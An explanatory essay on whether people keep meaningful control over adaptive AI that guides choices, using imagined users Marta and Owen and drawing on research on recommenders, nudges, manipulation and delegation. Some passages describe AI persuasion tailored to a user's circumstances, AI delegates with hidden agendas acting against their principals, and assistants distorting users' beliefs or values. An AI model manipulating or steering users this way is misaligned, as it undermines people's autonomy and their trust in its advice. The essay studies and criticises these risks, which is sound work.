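# Can people keep meaningful control over AI that guides their choices and adapts to them?

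## AI systems that guide choices, and the question of control

A choice-guiding system is software that proposes, ranks or assigns options for people and adjusts to their responses. A person may use several in a day. Marta, an imagined care worker, is learning Spanish and wondering about a new job. In the morning a route app proposes a way to work, and on her break a study app offers a lesson. A job site sends her six vacancies, and a shift scheduler gives her next week's hours. In the evening she asks a chat assistant whether to apply for one of the jobs. It recommends applying and offers to draft the letter. Tomorrow all five programs may propose something different, partly because of what she did today.

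People relied on recommendations long before software made them. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, gives the examples of friends, guidebooks and university rankings, and notes that people are usually relieved to have a recommendation. Recommender systems now do much of this work, selecting a few items from a large collection and suggesting them to a user. The items are often songs or news posts, but Ge, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, also include hotels, jobs and other people. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, extend the term to navigation services and chat assistants because these also respond to a request with a suggestion.

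Marta's control over all this matters for her autonomy, which is her ability to form aims she endorses on reflection and to act on them. Brown, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to go to work enough to do it every day, but she does not want to be someone who wants that. She would rather paint. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, adds that psychologists treat autonomy as an innate need and can measure it, but that nobody had yet formally defined what it means for a recommender system to respect it.

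### The guidance cycle

Marta's five programs look very different, but all of them can run the same cycle. The software collects data, builds a model of the person, scores the options, presents a few, records the response and updates the model. The language-learning app Duolingo is a good example because three people who built its personalisation software, Birdbrain, explained it in the IEEE Spectrum article *How Duolingo’s AI Learns What You Need to Learn*.

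Data collection starts with what a person enters when she registers and continues with nearly everything she does afterwards. Ge and colleagues separate explicit feedback, such as ratings and reviews, from implicit feedback, such as clicks and time spent on a page. Marta sees the registration form and the ratings she gives, but not the log of her clicks and how long she stays on each page.

The software uses these data to build a user model, which is the information it has stored or inferred about the user and draws on to choose what to offer her. Birdbrain's first version predicted the chance of a right answer from one number for the learner's ability and an estimate of the exercise's difficulty. The version that replaced it in May 2022 compresses a learner's whole history into 40 numbers, which is enough to show that she handles the past tense well and the future tense badly. A learner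 would probably understand little from the 40 numbers if she saw them. Brown notes that the groupings inside such models on social media need not match any familiar social category, and that having bought a novelty sweater may count for more than age or gender.

Software can also use its model of a user to tailor its arguments for an option. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment that held an AI's recommendation and evidence constant and varied whether its arguments drew on the participant's circumstances. Reconsideration rose from 35.0% to 59.2% when the arguments were tailored this way, with no detectable change in participants' ratings of the AI. Participants noticed the tailoring and still reported being more influenced, so awareness alone is hard to rely on as a safeguard.

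Next comes scoring, and scoring needs an objective: the quantity a developer builds or trains the system to increase, such as approval, time saved or tasks completed. Brown reproduces a simplified formula for a social media feed, which Thorburn, Bengani and Stray published in 2022:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

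"Pr" stands for the estimated probability, and dwell time is how long the user lingers. Suppose two posts differ only in their first three terms. Post A has a 20% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a comment and a 1% chance of a share, so it scores 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.36. For post B the chances are 5%, 10% and 5%, so it scores 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.85 and goes to the top, even though A is four times as likely to get a like. If all three weights were 1, A would win by 0.23 to 0.20. The user sees B at the top of her screen but doesn't see the weights that put it there.

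Duolingo's developers had to weigh engagement, measured as time spent on tasks in the app, against learning, measured as how quickly people moved on to harder material. Earlier product changes had often raised one and lowered the other, but the developers report that Birdbrain raised both in controlled tests. This is the company's account of its own product, and progress through the app's material is not quite the same as being able to hold a conversation in a new language.

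The system then narrows the options it presents. VentureBeat's *how duolingo uses ai in every part of its app* reports that Duolingo selects 14 exercises for one lesson from about 200 candidates. Other systems cut a larger share, and Ge and colleagues describe preliminary lists of thousands that shrink to a few items or a few tens. Marta can compare the six vacancies on her screen with each other, but she can hardly compare them with those the site left out.

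Adaptive software observes what its users do, but the same act can mean many things. Duolingo users don't finish about 20% of the lessons they start. The first version of Duolingo's Birdbrain model lost the data from those lessons. The second receives the data during the lesson, because the developers suspected that people often quit when the material gets hard. That may often be the reason, but a learner may also quit because her bus has arrived. Brown lists six possible reasons why a user might stop at a video for twelve seconds, including enjoyment, irritation and a spouse who has started talking, and argues that behaviour alone cannot distinguish between them.

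The cycle is completed when the system updates its estimates from the learner's answers. In Birdbrain's first version, a wrong answer lowered the estimate of the learner's ability and raised the estimate of the exercise's difficulty. Both estimates changed more when the result was surprising. Chess ratings work in much the same way. The first version retrained overnight and its successor updates within minutes, but Marta notices only that the next lesson is a little easier.

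### Suggesting, setting a default, assigning

How much a proposal constrains a person depends partly on what she must do to avoid following it. A suggestion, like the chat assistant's advice to apply, has no effect if she ignores it. A default takes effect unless she changes it. An assignment holds until someone releases her from it. If the scheduler gives Marta the Sunday shift, she needs help from a colleague or a manager to get out of it.

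Google Maps has a setting called "Prefer fuel-efficient routes," which is on by default and can lengthen a journey, according to Engadget's *What the leaf icon on Google Maps really means*. Google's help page says that with the setting on, the app considers fuel use alongside traffic and road conditions, and recommends the most efficient route if it takes roughly as long as the fastest one. With the setting off, the app doesn't consider fuel use in its recommendation. A driver who knows the setting exists can switch it off in a few taps.

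Suggestions are the weakest of the three in form, but people may still follow them often. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, analysed the chat histories of 300 regular users, who obtained their records under European data protection law and donated them. In 18.3% of exchanges the user followed a direction the model had proposed, in 24.6% the user did not follow the proposal, and in the rest the model proposed nothing. Users followed a little over two in five proposals. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one rose from about 11% to almost 50% between December 2022 and January 2026. These figures call for some caution, because a longer conversation gives more chances to follow a proposal, and accepting an offer to say more about a topic is a much smaller step than accepting advice about a job.

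### Guiding one person and coordinating many

Marta's route app also serves everyone else on the road, and advice that is good for each driver can be bad for all of them together. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes how, in 2017, navigation apps sent so many drivers off congested highways and through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents could not leave their driveways. In simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome, the variety of routes in use fell by up to 14% when every driver followed an app (TuttoAndroid, *Secondo uno studio i navigatori satellitari possono peggiorare il traffico*, 2026). Recommender systems in shops and media have a related effect, which *Social Physics* (2026) calls a diversity paradox. Each user chooses from a wider range, while the choices of the whole population grow more alike.

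Coordination deliberately guides many people at once so that their choices fit together, as when an app spreads drivers over several roads. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports that Google tried this in ten US cities, where a change in how Maps weighted busy stretches of road altered the recommended route on under 2% of trips. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) describes a planner that coordinates more explicitly by dividing its recommendations among the available routes. It accounts for the fact that only some travellers will comply, and that their willingness varies with traffic and with how well earlier recommendations turned out. A coordinated route and a personal one look the same to the driver, but they serve different objectives, and a driver who refuses a coordinated route may be refusing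 something that was never chosen for her benefit in particular.

### What a person might control

People who talk about staying in control of an AI system that guides their choices may mean control over a single choice, over the system's aim, or over the rules by which it learns. A person can easily have one of these kinds of control without the others.

Most of these programs let the user make each individual choice, but it is easy to overrate how much control this gives. Marta can turn left where the app proposes right. But *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), which examines how people delegate work to AI assistants, points out that making the final decision to use an AI's output does not by itself establish control over the action that output carries out. If Marta approves the assistant's letter after a glance, she has decided to send it but may not have decided on the starting date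 it offers.

Controlling an AI system's aim means having a say in what it optimizes for. The fuel setting in Google Maps gives drivers a small say by letting them choose whether routes take fuel use into account. Duolingo's developers, by contrast, say that they decide how to balance engagement and learning. A learner who cared only about speaking to her Spanish patients by the summer could refuse any given lesson, but she couldn't replace the company's aim with her own.

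The learning rules determine which behaviour counts as evidence, how quickly old evidence loses weight, and whether a person can correct what the user model records about them. Marta would have control over how the study app learns if she could tell it not to count closing a lesson on the bus as evidence.

Researchers on recommender systems have tended to define user control more narrowly. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) cites a 2010 definition of control as the ability to revise one's preferences, customise the recommendations and ask for a new set. These abilities are useful, and revising preferences does affect the user model, but the operator still controls the weights in the objective and the update rule. There can be decent reasons to keep some of this control from users. Ge and colleagues argue, for instance, that only designers should control a system's defences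 against manipulation, because hostile users would exploit any access to them.

### Learning from choices the system helped to produce

If these programs never changed, Marta could compare their proposals with her own aims and keep the ones that served her. Adaptation makes that comparison unreliable, because the programs learn from choices they helped to produce. Suppose the job site starts by showing her mostly care work because she works in care now. She clicks on those jobs because there is little else to click on. The site counts the clicks as interest and shows her more care work. After two months, the record contains strong evidence that Marta wants to stay in care, but nobody could tell from the record alone how much of that evidence reflects her own preferences and how much reflects the site's first guess.

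*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) divides this loop into three stages, from user to data, from data to model and from model back to user, and describes how it can reinforce itself. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation in which a program sent police officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers found crime where they went, and their reports fed the next prediction. Over time the simulated pattern of crime drifted away from the historical record. The researchers who built the simulation found they could correct this by making the program less likely to send officers back to a district as their own discoveries there entered the data. A loop of this kind can therefore be corrected, but only if people know which data the system helped to create.

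Outsiders seldom know how much a system's recommendations change what people choose. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that the available data typically record what users chose but not what the system had recommended just before, and platforms do not disclose how often they retrain their systems. A controlled experiment that gave recommendations to one group and not to another would help. But Pappalardo and colleagues observe that people in the untreated group are still affected by the choices of the treated people around them. According to *Social Physics*, many deployed systems have no untreated group.

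Influence alone cannot be the complaint against AI systems that guide choices. A good friend also learns from how Marta takes advice, and nobody thinks Marta less free for having friends. Pedreschi and colleagues grant that recommendations have always influenced people, but say the automated kind differs in how pervasive, persuasive, traceable, fast and complex it has become. Unlike the system, a friend has no objective set by a company, and Marta can ask her why she gave the advice. Marta needs some way to tell whether a system is helping her pursue her own aims (augmentation) or moving her towards someone else's (steering). That becomes harder if the system's behaviour changes what she wants, an effect known as preference shift.

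There are four competing views on whether people in Marta's position can stay in control. The first is that adaptive guidance erodes autonomy, because it influences people in ways they do not notice and would not endorse if they did. The second is that handing choices over can increase a person's control by freeing her time and attention for the aims she cares about most. The third is that designers can build control in by making a system's behaviour respond to the relevant human reasons and ensuring that its effects can be traced to people who understand it and answer for it. The fourth is that no design is enough while the operator can change the system at will, so the people it guides need rights they can enforce against the operator.

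## The view that adaptive guidance erodes autonomy

Owen, an imagined second-year student, has one free slot in his timetable. His university's planning app suggests a course in data analysis because students with similar marks have done well in it, and he signs up. In the spring, a careers site reads his transcript and ranks an internship at an insurance company first. It is paid and near his flat, so he accepts. A year later the same site recommends a permanent job at the company, which he also accepts. Every suggestion was sensible, and he could have turned any of them down. But at eighteen Owen had thought about becoming a teacher, and he never decided against it.

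People who believe that adaptive guidance erodes autonomy give four accounts of what goes wrong. The accounts rest on different premises, so an objection that refutes one may not affect the others.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) begins with the ways one person can get another to do something. A car-dealership manager who wants her staff to work late can tell them that summer shoppers come in the evening, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion. She can also threaten to sack anyone who refuses, which is coercion. In each case the staff know what she is doing and decide how to respond, even if coercion leaves them only one acceptable answer. But if she has no authority to sack anyone, her threat is manipulation, because the staff don't understand how she is influencing them.

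The argument about software builds on this contrast. People choose autonomously when they act for reasons they can recognise and endorse as their own. A hidden influence prevents this, because people can't weigh an influence they don't know about. Online services collect enough data to find each user's weak points, and they can rearrange what she sees to exploit them without her noticing. They can therefore take away her authorship of her choices, which is a harm even if she chooses well. Strictly, *Online Manipulation* requires only that an influence be hidden for it to count as manipulation. A shorter paper by the same authors, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), makes the exploitation of weaknesses part of the definition.

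This criticism also applies to human advisers who hide what they are doing. Suppose you have agreed that you shouldn't drink tonight, and your friends secretly arrange for you to come across articles about alcohol and weight gain. Even if you stay sober, as you meant to, Susser and colleagues say that your friends manipulated you. Friends who wave martinis under your nose have only tempted you, because you can see what they are doing.

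Practices at the ride-hailing company Uber are harder to judge. Its maps for drivers mixed current demand with predicted demand, and Susser and colleagues call this clearly manipulative because it misled drivers about where they could earn more. Uber also told drivers who tried to log off that they were, say, $10 short of earning $330. The messages took advantage of people's fondness for reaching goals, but they were neither hidden nor closely targeted, so Susser and colleagues don't count them as manipulation. They would worry if the app secretly set the earnings goal to match the bills a driver had coming due.

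Whether the argument applies to Owen depends on why the site listed the internship first. He assumed that it ranked vacancies by how well they suited him. If the insurer secretly paid for the top position, the site manipulated him. His request for a list doesn't excuse the site, because he didn't ask for one with paid placement. If the site did rank vacancies by fit, he has no grounds for complaint under this argument.

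The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too vague a test, since nobody knows every psychological mechanism behind an influence. Under that test, a government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packets might also have to explain why they work. Susser and colleagues reply that people only need to be able to rely on ordinary assumptions. Smokers can guess roughly what the warnings are for, but they would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid for the warnings.

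That seems a good enough answer for cigarettes, but adaptive software raises a difficulty that it doesn't resolve. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be intentional. A program that learns from drivers' responses could, through trial and error, end up sending its messages just before the rent is due because they work best then, though nobody at the company planned this or knew about it. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because they judge practices by what a reasonable person should expect to result from them, and a company that lets software optimise its messages might be expected to foresee such a result. A second difficulty is that influence can persist after it has been exposed, as it did in the experiment on tailored arguments described earlier. On this account, influence that a person has noticed and understood is not manipulation, however effective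 it remains.

### Nudges that keep adjusting

The argument in Yeung's *'Hypernudge'* (2016) covers more of the guidance people can see. A nudge, as Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use the word, is a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit in front of the cake is nudging her customers. Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle, even an ambulance, while Google Maps responds to each driver and works out a new route from where she is if she ignores a turn.

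Yeung calls this kind of guidance a hypernudge and describes three flows of information that sustain it. The software adjusts a person's options as her behaviour and surroundings change. It sends data about her back to the operator, who can store them and use them for other purposes. It also adjusts her options in response to trends across all users. A single change at Facebook can affect millions of people at once, far more than a speed hump, which affects one or two vehicles at a time.

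Her argument is roughly that hypernudging threatens people's autonomy even though it leaves every option open. The arrangement of options influences people, often without their thinking about it, and software can now rearrange the options continuously for each person. Commercial operators, she argues, use this power to steer people toward choices that suit the operators, and the usual safeguard of notice and consent doesn't make this legitimate.

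Small pushes can also add up, which is partly why the argument doesn't need any one nudge to be overwhelming. Suppose that Owen would have had a 50% chance of taking each of the three steps that led him to the insurance company, and that good placement on his screen raised each chance to 80%. He would still refuse one suggestion in five, but the chance that he takes all three would rise from 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) to 51.2% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These figures are invented, but real ones would multiply in the same way.

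The step about consent is the best supported. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year. She adds that people who agree to let a company process their data have not thereby agreed to let it deceive them. A cafeteria could put up a sign explaining why the healthy food is at the front, but the sign might weaken the nudge.

Yeung also recognizes that this criticism rests on a liberal theory of respect for individual choice, which gives no further grounds for objecting once a company discloses a technique and users properly consent to it. She therefore turns to writers in science and technology studies, who hold that a person's surroundings, including her devices, shape the self that consents. This may be true, but on its own the argument would also apply to Owen's parents and school, since they shaped him too.

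The objection to hypernudges has to rest on whose aims they serve and how many people they reach, rather than on personalisation and constant updating, since a good friend or tutor also adjusts her advice to the person. Google Maps therefore seems a poor example of lost autonomy, because the driver chose the destination and the app keeps finding ways to get her there. The hypernudge argument is strongest where people ask for guidance without having settled what it is for. Owen, for example, asked the careers site for internships without giving it a larger goal, and each choice he made then shaped what the site offered him next.

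### Decisions people cannot follow

Danaher compares Yeung's work with his own in *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, a post published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and finds that the two of them study the same phenomenon and reach fairly similar conclusions. His argument is about something else, though. People may know perfectly well that an algorithm is involved in a decision and still be unable to understand the decision or take part in it. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses the word "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He is writing about public decisions, such as whom to audit for tax evasion, and he sets out his argument in three lines:

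1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of decision-making.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. Software there assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know this saves space, but they can't find anything until the software plots a route for them. Danaher thinks knowing a system's general purpose is not enough when a public authority uses the system to exercise coercive power. Citizens must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision. Trade secrecy makes that difficult, and so does machine learning, which can produce rules that even the programmers struggle to interpret.

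Human experts are often hard to follow too, and Danaher accepts that his argument also applies to them. He models it on the philosopher David Estlund's case against "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best, and he regards today's deference to experts as a compromise that people should overcome if they can. He also considers guidance that people ask for, such as a personal AI assistant that explains the other algorithms that affect their lives. He fears that giving everyone such an assistant would make things worse, because people might passively accept what it tells them instead of working things out for themselves.

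A critic can challenge the first premise. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate the public's rights or its own obligations to the public. If that is correct, an opaque system might be acceptable as long as people had some other protection against those violations. Danaher himself wants to weigh the loss of understanding against the benefits of algorithms, which can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss and may sometimes be less biased than officials.

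The argument doesn't apply easily to Owen, because a careers site has no coercive authority over him. It would apply in full if he were unemployed and a public job centre stopped his benefits whenever he refused a vacancy that its software had picked. He still has a weaker complaint, which is that teaching never appeared on his list and he has no way to find out why or challenge the reason.

### Losing the habit of choosing

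The fourth argument has more force than the first three against guidance that is open, well meant and easy to refuse. Cosmos Institute's *AI vs. the Self-Directed Career* draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt, a German philosopher who wrote as machines were beginning to change society. In the essay's reading of Humboldt, people discover and develop their abilities largely through their work, so choosing that work is part of becoming who they are.

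The essay compares the capacity to direct one's own life to a muscle that weakens without use. Each time a person accepts a suggestion instead of deciding, that capacity gets less exercise. One delegated choice does no harm, but many can form a habit of passivity, until people lose both the ability and the desire to govern themselves. The essay calls this outcome "autocomplete for life" and considers it possible but not inevitable.

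This argument holds even when nothing is hidden, and it applies most strongly to guidance that people ask for, since they ask for it most often. It also applies to human helpers. A mother who fills in her son's university applications may leave him just as unpractised. The essay traces the problem back to the Industrial Revolution, and notes that about 80% of free workers in the early American economy were self-employed, compared with about 10% of Americans today. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a farmer's son who took over the farm worked for himself without necessarily having chosen farming.

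The habit argument relies mostly on the muscle comparison, which is an analogy. Some evidence supports the first half of the comparison. Varshney cites an experiment in which people who used predictive text produced shorter and more predictable writing. But the argument also requires that people choose less well, or care less about choosing, after the suggestions stop. This report later discusses the experiments on skill and deference that bear on this. It also matters which decisions people give up, since letting an app choose the way to the library probably takes away very little practice at choosing a career.

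The habit argument is most useful in Owen's case. At each step he sensibly compared the suggestion with the alternatives in front of him. But neither he nor the software, which scored only the next step, ever compared a life in insurance with a life in teaching, so nobody chose his career. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whom Susser and colleagues quote, wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better, and he feels even more strongly about choosing his own career.

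How much Owen has lost depends on the reasons he can now give for doing his job. Susser and colleagues don't expect autonomous people to reflect on every step, only to be able to give reasons they endorse when asked. If Owen can say that he likes finding the pattern in a messy claims file and values his free evenings, the job has become his own, and he has lost little beyond some practice and some knowledge of the alternatives. If he can only say that it was the next thing on the list, he has lost his part in deciding what his working life is for. He may not feel the loss until he is thirty-five, when the company closes and he has to make a large decision for the first time. A student whose uncle had found him the same three positions could have the same problem. The software differs mainly because it is always available and very many students use it.

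### Measuring the loss

If guidance erodes autonomy, the erosion should be detectable. Varshney proposes detecting it with self-determination theory, a branch of psychology which holds that people thrive when they satisfy their needs for autonomy, competence and good relations with others. The theory treats autonomy as the most important of these needs and defines it as having flexibility and control over processes and outcomes. Psychologists already have a questionnaire for it, the Index of Autonomous Functioning. It covers how well a person's actions fit her values, how much interest she takes in her own reasons for acting, and how far she resists control by others.

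The index was designed to measure individuals, but Varshney suggests giving it to many users of a recommender system and combining their scores to measure the system. Researchers have already done this with products for older people. Developers could then use feedback from people to train systems that respect autonomy better. Varshney did not run such a test, and he leaves open whether a mathematical definition of respect for autonomy could replace human subjects.

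The proposal suits some of the four arguments better than others. A habit of passivity might well show up in the scores if researchers followed the same users for several years, or compared them with similar people who didn't use the system. A few months would probably be too short, because the index measures a fairly stable trait. Hidden influence is much harder to detect this way, because the scores come from people's own answers, and people who have been successfully manipulated don't know they have anything to report. Using the scores for training is also risky, because a system rewarded for raising them could learn to make its users feel in charge without giving them more control.

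Such a questionnaire would also miss the loss that worries Jan Kulveit and his colleagues, whose 2025 paper introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" for a society-wide version of the problem. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* explains the idea with an imaginary hammer manufacturer. The owner likes her staff, but a competitor has bought robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply, so she must replace her workers or go out of business. Armies and governments come under the same pressure. Kulveit told CBS that states need citizens to pay taxes and fight, and he expects states to become less democratic if they stop needing them. He compares such states to oil states, which he says tend to be authoritarian because they don't depend on taxing most of their people. This can happen without anyone being deceived, through decisions as sensible as Owen's. But the scenario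 assumes that AI will outperform people at nearly all work and that competition will force almost every institution to use it. Someone could reject both assumptions and still think that Owen should have asked himself whether he wanted to teach.

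## The view that handing over choices can increase control

The case for delegation starts with people's limited attention. Every small choice uses some of it, so a person who hands over the small ones has more left for the choices that matter to her. Owen, for example, might have thought about teaching if he had spent less of his second year comparing phone contracts and bus times. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* takes the idea from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that society advances as people learn to do a greater number of important things without thinking about them.

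Suppose Marta, the care worker, saves 20 minutes a day by letting software plan her routes, pay her bills and reorder her groceries. Over a year she gains about 120 hours, enough for an evening course in Spanish. These figures are invented, and the argument works only if she keeps the time she saves, which she may instead spend on another app. Cosmos Institute estimates that people spend five hours a day on social media, streaming video and music. If recommendation engines steer two-thirds of that time, they already influence about a fifth of people's waking hours.

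### Delegating a task and keeping control of it

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci (2020), in *The Control Paradox*, points out that people often introduce a technology to improve their control over a task, and then fear losing control to it. He holds that people can delegate a task and still control it. *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (2014), an earlier paper he co-wrote, argues that a lack of direct, conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines. The hard part is working out how much people can delegate before the arrangement becomes unsustainable.

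Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, gives an example of indirect control. A passenger with a willing and competent chauffeur controls where the car goes by telling him where to go, just as a driver does by turning the wheel. Direct control can even be worse than indirect control. In a case Nyholm borrows from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a passenger tells a self-driving car on a highway to stop, and the car obeys at once and causes a crash.

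Delegation can still go wrong, and Di Nucci distinguishes between delegating, ceding and losing control. He draws a parallel with politics, where citizens hand power to representatives to govern themselves better. But he reads recent populist uprisings as a sign that voters feel disempowered and neglected. Those voters never drafted laws themselves, but they seem to feel that their representatives no longer answer to what they want. Di Nucci suggests a better understanding of delegation as a possible remedy.

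A delegate with motives of its own may withhold information or act against the intent of the person who gave it the task. Economists call this common situation the principal-agent problem. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though developers may specify their objectives badly. They expect this to change as agents begin to act for many different people and organisations. Marta's job site is already in this awkward position, because it works both for her and for the employers who advertise on it.

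### Choice engines

A good delegate can save a person time, and it may also know things she doesn't and avoid mistakes she would make. Cass Sunstein bases his case for "choice engines" on these further benefits. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) defines a choice engine as a tool that takes information about a person and her preferences and returns one or more recommendations. Someone shopping for a laptop might ask for one that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours on a charge.

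Sunstein starts from the failures of help that treats everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it. Home energy reports save money on average, but some households would pay not to receive them. In a large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A choice engine could give each kind of help only to people who want it or would benefit from it.

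A choice engine could also correct for present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to the future. Sunstein cites a study in which car buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs, in present value, only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Suppose one car costs $800 more than another but saves $2,000 in fuel, also in present value. Such a buyer would value the saving at only $320 to $780, so she would pick the cheaper car and end up $1,200 worse off. The engine could mark the efficient car as the best one for her and still show the others.

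How much control people keep depends on how strongly the engine steers their choices. Sunstein's examples range from a plain menu, through defaults and "are you sure?" messages, to an engine that forbids every option except the one it rates best. He favours giving people a lot of freedom to choose because they care about different things. Calboli and Engelen make a related case for "means paternalism", in which personalised nudges help people reach their own ends. But Calboli and Engelen doubt that governments can simply copy what has worked for companies.

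Sunstein also worries that choice engines may have biases of their own, including some that no human has shown. He fears that ill-informed or self-interested operators may use the engines to exploit the human weaknesses that the engines could correct. An engine for retirement savings could enrol workers in plans with high fees, and Sunstein calls an engine "fiendish" if it helps the provider instead of the workers. He wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation. He repeats the case for choice engines and these worries in *Liberal AI* (2026), where he adds that illiberal AI already exists.

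These worries all concern choice engines that work badly or for the wrong people, but Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, objects to engines that work well. It uses the argument about losing the habit of choosing, which it finds in John Stuart Mill. It also argues that a choice engine can increase agency, the capacity to get what you want, while eroding autonomy, which includes deciding what to want. Sunstein's engines steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias. That requires deciding whether a snack at ten at night is a lapse of self-control or a pleasure the person would defend, and Cosmos Institute says that the engine will make that decision.

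This objection is weaker for the car than for the snack. The buyer can say before she consults the recommendation engine whether she cares about money over ten years, and she can still use that standard afterwards, checking her fuel receipts to see whether the engine was right. For the snack, and even more for a career, there may be no such standard.

### How far the defence of mediation goes

Cosmos Institute argues in an essay that algorithmic mediation is not always bad for autonomy. People have always lived inside systems that make some decisions easier and others harder, such as law, schools and markets. Bureaucratic rules restrict people, but they also make the world predictable enough to plan in. The Institute ranks technologies by what they do to a person's judgement. Some augment it, extending her faculties while she still judges for herself. Others configure it by arranging her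 options, simulate it by producing candidate answers, or replace it by carrying out decisions.

Marta's chat assistant could do any of these. It augments her judgement if it tidies a letter whose points she chose, and simulates her judgement if it works out the points for her. It would replace her judgement if it applied for jobs without asking. The essay's defence covers augmenting and, with some reservations, configuring. The defence is weaker for simulation, where a person selects among ready-made answers and gets less practice at working problems out, and it mostly doesn't extend to replacement. The essay makes a partial exception for autopilots, because pilots still know how to fly and people use their judgement to set rules and supervise instead.

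The ranking is useful, but it measures only how much the software does, not how much the task matters. Automatic bill payment replaces Marta's judgement entirely, and she loses nothing she cares about. A single well-phrased suggestion about her career could matter far more, even though she still makes the decision.

### When a lost skill matters

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer a test that does take account of what the task is for. They devised it to study real conversations with the AI assistant Claude. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill need not cause any of these. They don't consider someone less empowered if she forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS. The loss matters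 when she needed the skill to perceive the world accurately, to sense what she values or to act on it.

A person can also be disempowered without losing any skills. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife against her own values. Or she might understand the facts and value the forest, but ask the assistant to draft her public comment because she is short of time. If she submits a draft that misstates her position, her action doesn't fit her values, even though she could have written the comment herself.

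They treat deference the same way. It is not a problem for children to defer to parents, or for adults to choose to defer to an authority, unless doing so distorts what they believe, value or do.

The obvious worry about the GPS example is that the receiver could fail. The definition doesn't count the value of a skill held in reserve, because it concerns how things turn out for a person in a given situation. Nyholm's account covers this value, since he calls control more robust if it survives in a wider range of circumstances. A sailor who can't read the stars has lost some robustness, but she can restore most of it with a second receiver and a paper chart. It is much harder to see what the backup would be for someone who can no longer tell what matters to her.

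### A route and a profession

In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, the software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis argues that whether it is wise or reckless to delegate work to an AI agent depends on the task and the controls. Nyholm's account of control helps identify which controls a delegator needs. He lists five aspects: whether a thing follows one's wishes, how well one understands it, whether one can monitor it, whether one can intervene, and whether one can change or stop it. For someone handing over a choice, these mean being able to specify what she wants, check what she got and revoke the arrangement.

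Suppose Marta uses a route app to get to a patient's house. She can specify the task almost completely by entering the address and asking the app to avoid tolls. She chose the destination before she opened the app, and most people seem to want to keep that choice. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) observes that most of us let Google Maps choose a route, and asks whether we are ready to let the car choose the destination.

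Marta can check the result from the house number and the clock. She can't tell whether another road would have been quicker, but she will notice if she is late every day. She can take back the choice of route at any junction, usually losing a few minutes. Tomašev and colleagues say that tasks differ in how easily someone can verify the outcome, how far the effects can be undone and how much success depends on preference. A route to a known address is an easy case in all three respects. Marta may forget the streets, but unless her phone dies or she wants to know her town, the loss passes the GPS test. She has probably gained control, since she reaches more of her patients on time.

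Now suppose she asks the chat assistant what she should do for a living. She can specify a minimum salary, no night shifts and a short commute, but not what she will care about after five years as, say, a hospital interpreter, because the work may change that. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, draws on the philosophers L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard. Paul argues that some experiences change what a person knows and values, so she can't fully assess them beforehand. Callard describes aspiration as working towards a value that one doesn't yet fully understand. Ji objects that much of the writing on AI assistants assumes people already have a goal or life plan for the assistant to serve, when people making such decisions may still be forming one.

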